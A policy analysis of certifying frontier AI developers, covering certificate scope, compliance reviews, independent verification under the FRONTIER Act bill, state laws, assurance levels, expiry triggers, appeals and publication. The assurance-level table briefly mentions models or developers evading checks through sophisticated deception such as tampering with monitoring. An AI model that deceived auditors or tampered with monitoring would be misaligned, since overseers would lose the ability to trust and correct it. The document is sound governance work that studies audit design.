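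Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. This description does not mention Google DeepMind, the part of Google that develops the Gemini models and wrote the company's frontier AI framework. OpenAI's wording is broader but does not clearly cover models that OpenAI is still testing or uses only internally, such as the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in.

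Certifiers can state such limits on the certificate itself. On a quality-management certificate for Google's cloud business, EY CertifyPoint disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified organisation, because it assessed only a sample. It also forbids the company from using the certificate to label products. Companies tend to be less restrained in their announcements. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) presents Google's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers a management system, as certifying a commitment.

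The certificates are still useful. If a developer kept no record of who approved a release and on what evidence, an auditor would struggle to check whether the developer had followed its framework.

### Compliance with the developer's own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to check compliance. The reviewer can apply the framework as written, break it down into specific controls and check each one, or turn it into a set of processes and rate how mature each is.

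A company might promise to "evaluate models for biological risk before release". One control might be that the head of biosecurity signs the test report before the release date. The reviewer could then check the signature and date for each of the last four releases. A process rating would cover whether the company plans, runs and reviews such tests in a way that other staff could repeat.

Checking against controls gives clearer results, but whoever writes the controls decides how strict the review is. A developer that wrote its own could make a demanding promise easy to meet, for instance by requiring a signature on a report but not requiring anyone to read it. The certificate should therefore come with the list of controls.

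Some promises are too vague for any reviewer to check. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. Nothing it did could break that promise. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI called its own risk thresholds "speculative". Homewood and colleagues recommend conditional commitments instead, in which a stated event triggers a stated action. For example, Anthropic could have promised to get written opinions from two outside biologists whenever a model came within 10% of a threshold. Where a promise remains vague, they would let the reviewer report that compliance could not be determined. This is better than a pass, which would credit the developer with keeping a promise it could not break.

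A precise framework may still be weak, and the developer can weaken it further after a certifier has examined it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 30 days after making a material change to publish its reasons. It could raise a danger threshold and, the next day, release a model that would have failed under the old one. An auditor would find that the developer had complied throughout, unless the new threshold broke the federal minimum requirements.

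The standard can change even when its text does not. Homewood and colleagues report that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have released. If a rival released a more dangerous model, such a company might relax its own safeguards and still comply. A certifier can't prevent this, but it can list every change to the framework since the last certificate and say whether each model would have passed under the earlier version.

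Compliance reviews can be useful even when a developer's framework is weak. Research in other fields suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and they sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management. The board also learns whether staff follow the rules it approved. But employees may keep quiet if they fear retaliation or would profit from a model's release, so Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews and anonymous surveys.

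Homewood and colleagues compared possible reviewers in May 2025 and found that few organisations had all the necessary skills. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo understood frontier models but had not done compliance reviews, while the large accounting firms had the opposite strengths. Two of the three approaches Homewood and colleagues outline therefore pair an accounting firm with AI or other specialists. In both, the developer would delay certain actions, such as a release, until it complied in key areas.

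### Whether two assessors would agree on adequacy

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would have an IVO judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could reach different judgments from the same test results.

Suppose two IVOs both expect a catastrophe to cost $1 trillion (the figures here are invented). One puts the chance that the model contributes to such a catastrophe at 1 in 20,000 a year, an expected annual loss of $50 million. The other puts it at 1 in 500, an expected annual loss of $2 billion. Neither can prove the other wrong, because no comparable catastrophe has happened.

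They also have to decide whether to count everything users gain from the model or only what they gain beyond the best model already on sale. The total might be $20 billion a year, of which users could get all but $500 million from the existing model. The new model would pass on either estimate of the risk if the total counts, but only on the lower estimate if just the extra $500 million does.

Dividing the yearly benefits by the cost of the catastrophe gives the break-even probability, which is 1 in 2,000 a year if the IVO counts only the additional $500 million, and 1 in 50 if it counts the full $20 billion. In the second case, a popular model could pass with a 1 in 60 chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, which few people would call adequate mitigation.

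The bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives gives IVOs some guidance on how to count risks, but hardly any on how to count benefits. It excludes publicly accessible information only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so an IVO could not exclude information merely because a rival's chatbot also gives it out. The bill has no matching rule for benefits that a rival's chatbot also provides. An IVO would be strict if it counted the whole risk but only the benefits that rivals' models don't already provide. If it counted both in full, it would pass almost any widely used model.

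The word "ensure" is another source of disagreement. An IVO that read it as requiring confidence would use a pessimistic estimate of the risk and pass fewer models than one that read it as "more likely than not" and used its best estimate.

The under secretary could settle several of these points, because the bill calls for regulations on minimum requirements for assessments. Those regulations could specify which benefits count, how to value deaths and injuries, and how cautious the estimate of risk should be. IVOs would then disagree mainly about probabilities, and no regulation can remove that disagreement.

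Assessors are more likely to agree on the evidence, such as whether a team of attackers got past the safeguards or whether the monitoring system raised an alarm, than on the verdict. An IVO should report these findings separately from its conclusion and state the probability at which benefits and risks would balance. A reader who thinks the IVO exaggerated the benefits could then still use the rest of its work.

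### Letting the methods change

A law that named today's benchmarks could soon force certifiers to use worthless tests, as the rapid saturation of FrontierMath suggests. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by having each IVO propose its own methods. An applicant for a licence would also have to explain how it would keep those methods up to date. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate. The under secretary could also set up expert panels on particular risks to advise on licensing.

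An IVO would lose its licence if it departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, but also if new technology made its methods obsolete. An IVO whose main test is saturated would therefore have to replace the test without departing from its plan, which it could do if the plan included a procedure for replacing tests. The bill does not specify whether the under secretary would have to approve each replacement. Approval would cause delays, but without it, an IVO could swap a test that its client was about to fail for an easier one. To guard against this, the IVO could record its questions, measures and pass marks before it sees any results, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

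The rule on obsolete methods also gives IVOs a reason to keep quiet about tests that no longer work. An IVO will often be the first to notice that one of its tests has stopped working, but reporting this gives the under secretary grounds to revoke its licence. Regulations could remove this incentive by allowing an IVO that promptly reports the problem a fixed period, such as 60 days, to replace the test. The IVO should also review past findings that relied on the test. If a favourable finding no longer held, the bill would already require a new report.

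SB 813, the California law on voluntary IVOs, requires regular review of the criteria. A scheduled review lets the state re-examine an IVO's methods without anyone first having to accuse the IVO of using obsolete ones. But AI can change a great deal between reviews, so California will also need a way to act on urgent problems.

### The case for common standards

If every certifier chooses its own tests, customers and regulators cannot easily compare two certificates, and opinion shopping becomes easier. The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, raised a related objection to the state's plans for auditors. It said California would be registering auditors before the profession had agreed what a good audit involves, and the public might trust them more than their methods deserved.

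The objection to auditing before standards are settled has some force, since two registered auditors could use the word "compliant" for quite different findings. But waiting would delay audits that could teach standards writers what works. AB 1405 partly answers the objection by requiring auditors to disclose the standards they use, and its 2029 start date leaves time to write better ones.

International standards have so far developed slowly and mostly cover management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, came about two years after ISO/IEC 42001. CEPA reports that in January 2026 the United Kingdom's accreditation service accredited the British Standards Institution as the first certifier under its ISO/IEC 42001 scheme. Neither standard specifies how to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The United States promotes a voluntary framework from its National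 Institute of Standards and Technology, but the framework has no comparable official certificate.

In July 2026, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC published the first European standard designed to help companies comply with the AI Act. It covers how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document quality control. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, providers that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the relevant requirements. The standard is narrower than ISO/IEC 42001 but has more legal weight. It offers little help to a certifier of frontier developers, because the Act regulates general-purpose models separately.

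Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI audits that were detailed enough to use. They want auditors to follow common criteria and a common process, but to choose their own methods and widen an audit when they discover something unexpected. For example, a standard could require every certifier to test whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards and to report how many people tried and for how long, but let each certifier choose the attacks. Readers could then compare the effort behind two certificates, even though developers would not know in advance which attacks to prepare for.

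### How much assurance a certificate gives

A certificate could also state which of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit reached. The levels differ in time, access and cost.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; one system and a limited number of internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; abilities that take skill to bring out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
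| AAL-2 | Months; several systems, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and power to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

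An assurance level describes confidence in the finding, so a certifier could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1, the certifier relies heavily on what the developer tells it. At AAL-2, it repeats some of the developer's own tests, which can reveal that the developer published only favourable results.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They thought AAL-2 might follow by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if investment began soon. METR's arrangement with Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1, since METR's staff have employee-level access. But they cannot see the models' architecture, so the arrangement falls short of the full access that AAL-3 requires.

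For the biggest companies, cost is likely to be a smaller obstacle than the shortage of assessors. The FRONTIER Act would count a developer as very large at $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Two AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each would cost $6 million over the same period, or about 0.06% of that spending.

### Expiry dates and events that should reopen a certificate

An expiry date ensures that somebody reviews the certificate again even if nobody reports a problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest a compliance review every 12 months in their two more demanding approaches. That interval is reasonable for a company's governance but too long for findings about a model. If an audit takes four months and the developer releases a new model every three, the audited model will already have a successor when the certifier signs the certificate.

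Brundage and colleagues would match the interval to the pace of change. An auditor would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, carry out extra reviews after major training runs, releases and incidents, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. The certificate would state the assumptions behind it and lose its validity, or drop to a lower level, when an important one no longer held. Events that should reopen at least part of a certificate include the following:

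- The developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or loosens a filter.
- It releases the model's weights or lets customers fine-tune the model.
- It changes its framework, or the person responsible for safety leaves or loses authority.
- A serious incident casts doubt on the safeguards.
- Somebody finds a defect in a test on which the certificate relies.

Brundage and colleagues note that experts have not agreed how much a model's abilities must grow before it needs recertification. If every small update reopened the certificate, it would always be under review and readers would stop paying attention to it. The FRONTIER Act would leave the threshold to regulations, which would have to define a "substantial modification" of a model within 180 days of enactment.

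ISO's rules for product certifiers require clients to report important changes, but a certifier should not depend on these reports alone. At AAL-2, auditors would develop statistical signatures of the models they examine and use them to check whether customers are getting those same models.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would also have to issue a new report if the repairs it had recommended were no longer enough, or if a developer's earlier response had become misleading. It would have seven days to send the report to the developer and the under secretary. The developer would have seven days to respond, and the IVO another seven to judge the response. The under secretary might receive the response and the IVO's judgment up to four weeks after the IVO discovered the problem. A certificate could be marked "under review" during that time so that customers would not rely on a finding the certifier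 no longer trusted.

### A sample certificate

The certificate below is for an invented developer. It certifies compliance only and gives separate expiry rules for findings about the company and about its models.

| Item | Text of the certificate |
|---|---|
| Developer and certifier | Example AI; Example Assurance |
| Basis | Compliance with Example AI's frontier AI framework, versions 3.0 and 3.1, from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2028 |
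| Level | AAL-2: four months' work, access to internal records and interviews with 22 employees |
| Models | Model A, as released on 3 May 2028, and Model B, which Example AI uses only internally |
| Findings | Example AI kept 35 of its 40 commitments and broke one, by reviewing the internal use of Model B nine days late. Example Assurance repeated 6 of the 30 tests for biological risk and got similar results. |
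| Too vague to check | Four commitments, which the annex lists |
| Changes to the framework | On 10 March 2028, version 3.1 raised the limit for help with cyberattacks. Model A would have exceeded the old limit. |
| Not established | That either model is safe, that the framework is adequate, that Example AI's other models comply, or that nobody concealed evidence |
| Validity | Findings on governance: until 30 September 2029. Findings on a model: until the same date, or until Example AI trains it further, gives it new tools or weakens its safeguards, or until somebody finds a serious defect in the tests. |

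Example Assurance granted the certificate even though the review was nine days late, because it considered the lapse minor. A real scheme would have to specify which failures lead to a refusal, since one certifier might forgive a delay that another would not. The FRONTIER Act's compliance auditors would face the same problem, because they would report whether a developer had "substantially complied".

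Example AI would probably most like to leave out the entry on changes to the framework. The company followed its rules, but only because it had relaxed them eight weeks before releasing Model A. The entry on vague commitments gives the company a reason to reword those four commitments before the next audit.

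## Appeals against a certifier's decision

If Example Assurance had refused Example AI a certificate because of the nine-day delay, the developer would probably have wanted someone else to review the decision. ISO standards require ordinary certifiers to offer an appeal. The new laws in California and Illinois don't let a developer appeal an assessor's finding. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, wouldn't either, although it sets out in detail how a developer could contest an emergency order.

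A dispute over an assessment can take five forms.

| Procedure | Who starts it | Who decides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of fact | The developer, while the report is a draft | The assessor that wrote the draft | Mistakes in the report |
| Appeal | The developer, after the decision | People who took no part in the decision | A refusal, suspension or withdrawal |
| Complaint | Anyone | The certifier, its accreditation body or a regulator | The certifier's conduct, and sometimes a certificate |
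| Assessor's own appeal | An assessor that may lose its licence or registration | The licensing authority | The assessor's right to work |
| Court review | Someone with a legal claim | A judge | Usually whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one |

Suppose a certifier concludes that a model's safeguards fail, but the developer notices that the certifier tested a version without the latest repairs. The developer can ask for a correction while the report is still a draft, but has to appeal once the certifier has refused the certificate. A biologist who thinks the certifier passed a dangerous model can't appeal and can only file a complaint.

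### Appeals and complaints under the ISO standards

ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certifier that refuses certification to identify its reasons, so that the client knows what to argue against. Clause 7.13, which IAS sets out in full, governs the appeal. The certifier must acknowledge the appeal, confirm that it concerns certification work for which the certifier is responsible, gather and verify the necessary information as far as possible, and give the client formal notice of the outcome. It must also record every appeal and what it did to resolve it. The certifier's top management must consider appeals and complaints at least once a year, so it should notice a run of successful appeals against one auditor's work.

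Someone who took no part in the certification work must decide the appeal, or at least review and approve the decision. The two-year wait for the client's former employees and consultants applies here too. But the person who decides may be a colleague of the auditor whose work is in dispute. This is a greater concern at an AI evaluator with a dozen staff than at a certifier with hundreds of auditors, because the smaller organization may find it hard to find anyone who took no part in the assessment.

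Clause 7.13 sets no deadline, lists no acceptable grounds, and does not specify whether a certificate remains valid during an appeal, so certifiers decide these points themselves. DNV, for example, normally allows ten working days for an appeal and treats a suspended certificate as invalid. Certifiers must provide information about their appeal procedures on request (US Department of Agriculture [USDA] checklist, 2019), so a developer can compare procedures before signing a contract.

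The appeals clause of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, has much the same structure. The people who handle an appeal must not have carried out the audit or made the decision. The certifier may not discriminate against a client for appealing, must send progress reports, and must take into account the results of similar past appeals. This last duty would be valuable for frontier AI because a certifier that had once excused a nine-day delay would have to explain why it would not excuse another.

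Anyone can complain, but complainants have weaker rights than clients. The certifier must tell a client the outcome of its appeal, but need only inform a complainant "whenever possible". The client must cooperate with the investigation. If the certifier substantiates a failure to meet the requirements, it must decide what to do about the certificate, and may suspend or withdraw it. An outsider can therefore cause a developer to lose its certificate, but will probably never see the evidence, because the certifier must keep the client's information confidential.

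A dissatisfied client can complain to the accreditation body, but clause 7.13 does not provide a further appeal to it. The accreditation body can check whether the certifier followed the standard, for instance whether the person who rejected the appeal had taken part in the audit. It can make the certifier correct its procedure and can suspend the certifier's accreditation, but it does not normally issue the certificate itself. Auditors of frontier developers don't yet have an accreditation programme, so their clients can't yet make such a complaint.

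### Corrections before a report is final

Many disputes need not become appeals. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the certifier to tell the client about every failure it finds and, if the client wants to fix the problem and continue, to explain what further checks would be needed. According to notes that USDA reproduces, explaining findings and clarifying requirements does not count as forbidden consultancy. An auditor can therefore ask a developer whether the records are complete and the test ran on the right model before the decision is made.

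None of the American laws and bills requires an assessor to show the developer a draft. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer and the under secretary would receive an IVO's report at the same time, so a mistake such as a wrong version number could reach the government before the developer could point it out.

Letting a developer comment on a report can also turn into a negotiation. For example, Wijk and colleagues changed some of the emphasis and tone of the Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. A scheme could limit comments to errors of fact, allow perhaps five working days for them, and require the assessor to record each change and the reason for it. An appeal panel or regulator could then tell whether the developer's comments had corrected the report or softened it.

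### Notified bodies in the EU

Article 44 of the EU AI Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, "including on conformity certificates issued". If a certified high-risk AI system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision.

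The article does not specify who runs the procedure, how long it may take, whether a withdrawal stands during the appeal, or who may appeal. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have opened the procedure to parties with a legitimate interest in the decision, but the final text drops that phrase. The reference to certificates already issued suggests that somebody might appeal against an approval, which the provider that received it would rarely want to do. Patients' groups could try to use this wording to challenge a certificate for a diagnostic tool, but they might not succeed.

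Frontier AI developers cannot use Article 44 for their models, because notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models. The article does show that legislators can require an appeal procedure in a single sentence and leave the details for later.

### Laws in California and Illinois

The table compares what the American texts provide.

| Scheme | Developer that disputes a finding | Assessor that may lose its status | Outsider |
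|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | No appeal | The agency must write procedures for ending a designation; no hearing specified | No specific route |
| California AB 1405 (law) | No appeal | Written notice and a chance to cure or contest | May report an auditor's misconduct |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | No appeal | No licence to lose | May report a safety incident |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), IVO's findings | A written reply | No hearing specified | May report a safety incident |
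| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency orders | A hearing, a request to rescind the order, and a court | Does not apply | No specific route |

The lack of an appeal matters least under SB 813, since the service is voluntary and a developer that dislikes an IVO's conclusion can stop using it. An IVO has more at stake because it can lose its designation. The enacted text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires the state agency to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These procedures must take account of factors including conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. The law does not require the agency to hear the IVO first, though the agency could include a hearing in its procedures.

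AB 1405 is clearer about the auditor's rights. Before removing an auditor from the register, the agency must give the auditor written notice of its grounds and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant in good standing has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates under its own procedures.

The same law gives outsiders a complaint procedure. According to CalMatters, any natural person will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. This excludes a developer as a company, but not its head of compliance. The agency can choose whether to investigate, and must keep each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward. Even a successful complaint would not change the audit report. If an auditor wrongly found that a developer had ignored its safety protocols,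 the state could remove the auditor and leave the finding in place.

Audits in Illinois are compulsory, so a developer can't avoid an unwelcome finding by withdrawing. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to describe any material deviation and explain the rationale for it. This gives a conscientious auditor a reason to include the developer's side, but the developer has no right to reply.

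The developer's real chance to contest the finding would come in court. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If the attorney general sued, the developer could present its own evidence that the auditor was wrong. Otherwise, the developer would have no comparable opportunity, even if customers had left because of the audit.

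Outsiders cannot bring such a lawsuit because the law creates no private right of action (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Officials may review critical safety incidents that outsiders report, but are required to review only those that developers report. The state agency in charge will issue guidance on the law, which it could use to recommend that auditors answer complaints and let developers comment on drafts.

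### Replies to an IVO under the FRONTIER Act

Under section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the 14-day reply and the IVO's opinion seven days later concern only the recommended corrections. The bill includes no way for the developer to argue that the finding itself is wrong.

A developer could still write that it planned no correction because the IVO had tested an old version of the model. If the IVO agreed that the developer needed to do nothing, it would in effect withdraw its finding. But the partner who signed the report could also sign the opinion. ISO/IEC 17065 would not allow this in an appeal. That partner would face conflicting pressures, because admitting a serious mistake might raise doubts about the IVO's licence, while upholding the finding might lose the IVO the client. Seven days is also too short to repeat a month of attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

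The closest thing to an appeal in section 5 is the under secretary's power to order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. A developer that thought an IVO had made a mistake could ask for a new assessment, as could anyone who thought an IVO had been too lenient. The under secretary would not have to answer either request, and the bill does not require a different IVO to do the new assessment.

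A developer may not need much more protection than this while the bill attaches no penalty to a finding of inadequacy. The finding could still hurt the developer's business, since the developer would have to publish a summary within 30 days. If officials could also order corrections, as Representative Trahan's revised bill proposes, an error by an IVO would do more harm and an appeal would matter more. The under secretary could probably create an appeals process by regulation, because the bill allows any rules reasonably necessary for overseeing IVOs.

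Under the bill, an IVO's immunity covers losses that result when a catastrophic risk materialises, but it doesn't appear to cover a developer's claim that a careless refusal to certify broke the IVO's contract or drove away customers. An IVO would therefore have more reason to fear being sued by a developer it had wrongly failed than by the victims of a developer it had wrongly passed. A contract could reduce this pressure by requiring the developer to use an agreed appeal procedure and give up claims over findings made in good faith.

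The bill does not mention a hearing for an IVO that faces losing its licence. However, general US administrative law normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking its licence, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action. The IVO could ask a federal court to review a final decision to revoke.

### Review of emergency orders

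Section 8 of the bill provides much stronger rights, because an emergency order could stop a developer from training, releasing or using a model. Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary of commerce would have to notify the developer and let it respond or fix the problem, unless the danger was too close. Suppose the secretary served such an order on 1 March 2028:

- By 11 March, the developer could apply for an expedited hearing. It would get access to all the information on which the secretary had relied, and the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.
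- By 10 April, if the developer applied on the last possible day, the secretary would have to decide.
- On 15 April, the provisional order would lapse unless the secretary had replaced it with a final one.
- On 14 July, a final order issued on 15 April would lapse unless the secretary renewed it on the basis of a new finding.

A developer could shorten this by acting quickly. If it applied on 2 March, the secretary would have to decide by 1 April, and the provisional order would lapse by 8 April unless a final order followed. The developer could also ask the secretary at any time to rescind the order, and would get an answer within 14 days. The secretary could summarily reject a second request based on no new facts.

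The hearing would be thorough but not independent, because the secretary would decide whether to uphold their own order, even if a hearing officer they chose conducted the hearing. A certifier that handled appeals this way would violate ISO/IEC 17065.

An independent judge would become involved only after a final order. Until then, courts could hear constitutional claims but could not review, suspend or stay the provisional order. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a developer might lose up to 45 days of sales and never be able to challenge the order's factual basis in court. The bill forbids a second provisional order against much the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

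The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would have exclusive jurisdiction over final orders and would have to set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit. Suing would not automatically suspend the order. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This test is deferential, so a judge might uphold the order even if they would have weighed the evidence differently. The developer could appeal within 30 days of the judgment.

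A developer could not ignore a final order and dispute its validity later, because the court enforcing it could not re-examine that question. This rule makes sense when delay could be catastrophic, but ordinary litigation might well outlast a 90-day order. The duty to expedite the case therefore matters to the developer, as does the court's power to stay the order while it decides.

The secretary could also be wrong to decline to act on an IVO's warning, but the bill gives outsiders no hearing on that decision. American courts would be unlikely to intervene, since the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

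### How one-sided appeals change the errors

Appeals usually come from developers that a certifier has refused, since one that was wrongly approved has no reason to object. The following example uses invented figures to show why this matters.

Suppose 100 developers apply for a certificate, of which 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe. The certifier misjudges 10% of each group, so it wrongly approves 2 unsafe developers and wrongly refuses 8 safe ones. It also correctly refuses 18 unsafe developers, which brings the total refused to 26.

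All 26 refused developers appeal. The appeal panel reverses 75% of the 8 wrong refusals, which gives 6 safe developers their certificates. It also reverses 10% of the 18 correct refusals, which certifies another 1.8 unsafe developers on average. Total errors fall from 10 to 5.8, but wrongful approvals rise from 2 to 3.8. The share of certified developers that are unsafe rises from 2.7% to 4.6%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much more harm a wrongful approval does than a wrongful refusal. If it does *k* times as much, the appeals prevent 6 units of harm and add 1.8*k*, so they are worthwhile only if *k* is below about 3.3. That may well be the case for a toy with a slightly wrong label. Most people would put *k* far higher when the possible harm is a catastrophe, and the certifier would then do better to offer no appeal than to offer this one.

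Other arrangements give different results, as the table shows with rounded averages.

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| All refused developers appeal | 2 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| The same, with a panel that demands stronger evidence | 4 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Refused developers appeal, and outsiders challenge ten approvals | 2.9 | 3.1 | 6 |
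| Refused developers appeal, and outsiders challenge every approval | 9.2 | 2.3 | 11.5 |

The panel that demands stronger evidence reverses half of the wrong refusals and 2% of the right ones. It makes more errors overall than the original panel, but it is still worthwhile for any *k* up to about 11. For catastrophic risks, a developer should therefore have to show that the refusal was wrong, not just raise a doubt about it.

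In the fourth arrangement, one of the ten challenged approvals is assumed to be wrong, and the original panel is assumed to reverse 75% of wrong approvals and 10% of right ones. This arrangement is better than appeals by developers alone if *k* is above 1.2. Challenging every approval works badly because 72 of the 74 approvals were right, and reversing 10% of those takes certificates from about seven safe developers to catch one or two unsafe ones. Letting outsiders challenge approvals helps only if weak challenges are filtered out.

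### Grounds and the choice of panel

An appeal panel can decide some questions afresh, because another qualified person can check whether the certifier tested the wrong version of a model, misread a log, relied on a defective benchmark or used an auditor who owned shares in the client. A panel that finds such an error should correct the decision or send the case back to the certifier.

Two honest assessors can reach opposite conclusions about adequacy from the same evidence. If the appeal panel replaced the certifier's judgement with its own, an appeal would give the developer a second opinion, and an unsafe developer would always have a reason to ask for one. The panel should therefore uphold a reasonable judgement about adequacy even if its members would have decided otherwise. The drawback is that some overly strict refusals would stand, as would some overly lenient approvals if outsiders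 could challenge them.

A developer that strengthens its safeguards after being refused certification should apply for a new assessment rather than appeal, because the improvements do not show that the refusal was wrong. Limiting developers to one appeal per decision, unless new evidence about the original facts appears, would prevent them from appealing repeatedly until one appeal succeeded by chance.

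An appeals panel needs people who can understand the evidence and have no stake in the result. A small certifier may have nobody suitable, so several certifiers could share a panel. Its members might include a biologist, a machine-learning specialist and an experienced auditor, none of whom worked on the case. A shared panel would be independent of each certifier's management, and its members would see enough cases to notice when one certifier was unusually strict. Certifiers that compete for clients might not trust rivals' staff on the panel, and developers would worry about trade secrets, so an accreditation body or regulator could appoint the members and bind them to confidentiality. The members would also need the same access to the developer's records as the original assessor, or the developer could win an appeal by showing them only favourable records.

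### Time limits and the refusal in the meantime

Frontier models change so quickly that a slow appeal may end in a ruling on a model the developer has already replaced. Reasonable limits for disputes about documents would be ten working days to file an appeal and 30 days to decide it. If the panel has to repeat tests, it may need longer, but it could settle the other points first.

Whether a refusal stands during an appeal can matter as much as the final result. In the worked example, suppose every appeal takes 40 days and no developer may release its model without a certificate. If refusals stand, 8 safe developers wait 40 days each, a total of 320 days of unnecessary delay. If an appeal suspends the refusal, 18 unsafe developers can release their models for 40 days each, a total of 720 days of exposure to risk. Letting refusals stand is then the better rule unless a day's delay for a safe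 developer is more than 2.25 times as bad as a day's exposure to an unsafe developer's model. Letting refusals stand also removes any incentive to appeal merely to gain time.

Withdrawing a certificate from a model already in use is harder, because hospitals or businesses may depend on the model. A panel could let existing customers continue under tighter monitoring while stopping new sales and the riskiest functions. The secretary could make similar distinctions in emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, by restricting a model for particular users or purposes. If the danger were imminent, though, even a hospital might have to switch to another model while the panel considered the case.

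### Challenges from outsiders

Developers challenge only refusals, so allowing outsiders to challenge approvals provides a counterweight. Outsiders may also know things the certifier missed. A security researcher might have found a way round a safeguard, or a former employee might know that the developer prepared its staff for the certifier's interviews.

A right to challenge approvals is also easy to misuse. A competitor could try to delay a rival's release, and an organisation opposed to all frontier AI could challenge every certificate on principle. Most outsiders would know too little to make a strong case, because they cannot see the confidential evidence. Sharing it with them would be risky, because a detailed account of how safeguards fail would help attackers.

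A scheme could require an outsider who challenges a certificate to identify a specific error or new fact and to disclose any commercial interest in the outcome. Someone independent of the certifier would screen these challenges and pass on the serious ones. The certificate would remain valid in the meantime unless the evidence suggested immediate danger. An outsider whose challenge was rejected should at least be told why, which ISO's complaint rules do not guarantee.

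A public official with access to the full file could challenge a certifier's decision more effectively than most outsiders. The official would accept tips from researchers, employees and insurers, and could act on them without disclosing secrets to those who sent them. The FRONTIER Act would already give the under secretary much of the power needed, including access to unredacted reports and supporting material on request. The bill would have to add a duty to consider credible challenges and answer them within a fixed time. It might also assign the task to someone other than the under secretary, who would license the IVOs and might be reluctant to admit that one of them had approved an unsafe developer.

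## Publishing certificates, refusals and reports

Outsiders can challenge a certificate only if they know it exists, and customers can avoid a developer that failed an assessment only if they know it failed. Certifiers in other industries publish very little beyond the names of those they have approved. Illinois SB 315, a law whose audits begin in 2028, requires much more to be published, as would the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill. Under both, the developer publishes the report and may redact parts of it first.

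### What there is to publish

A certification can involve an application, an approval or refusal, a later suspension or withdrawal, the reasons for each decision and a full report. Any of these could go to the public, a regulator or other certifiers, which have different uses for them.

A hospital about to buy an AI model mainly wants to know whether the certificate is valid today. A regulator may have to act on the findings, so it needs the whole report. If a developer has failed elsewhere, a second certifier would like to know which test it failed. A biologist who suspects an approval was wrong needs enough of the reasoning to find the mistake.

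A scheme can publish the outcome of a certification while withholding test details that could help an attacker. News that Example Assurance refused Example AI a certificate could drive away customers, but it would give an attacker almost nothing to work with. A page explaining how testers got past the company's safeguards could be dangerous whether or not customers read it.

### What the ISO standards require

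ISO/IEC 17065, as IAS sets it out, requires a certifier to keep a list of the products it has certified, the standard each one meets and the client's name. The certification scheme determines how much of this list the certifier must publish or provide on request. At a minimum, the certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a given certificate is valid. ISO/IEC 17021-1 has a similar rule for management-system certificates.

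Nearly everything else is confidential, including what the certifier hears about a client from complainants or regulators. The certifier may release information that the client has published or agreed to release, or that a law or contract allows it to release. It must tell the client in advance what it intends to make public.

The standard does not require a certifier that refuses an application to tell anyone except the client, and the confidentiality clause normally prevents wider disclosure. A refusal therefore becomes public only if the client announces it, a law requires disclosure or the contract permits it. The owner of a scheme for frontier AI could publish refusals without waiting for ISO to change its rules if it put a clause permitting publication in every certification agreement.

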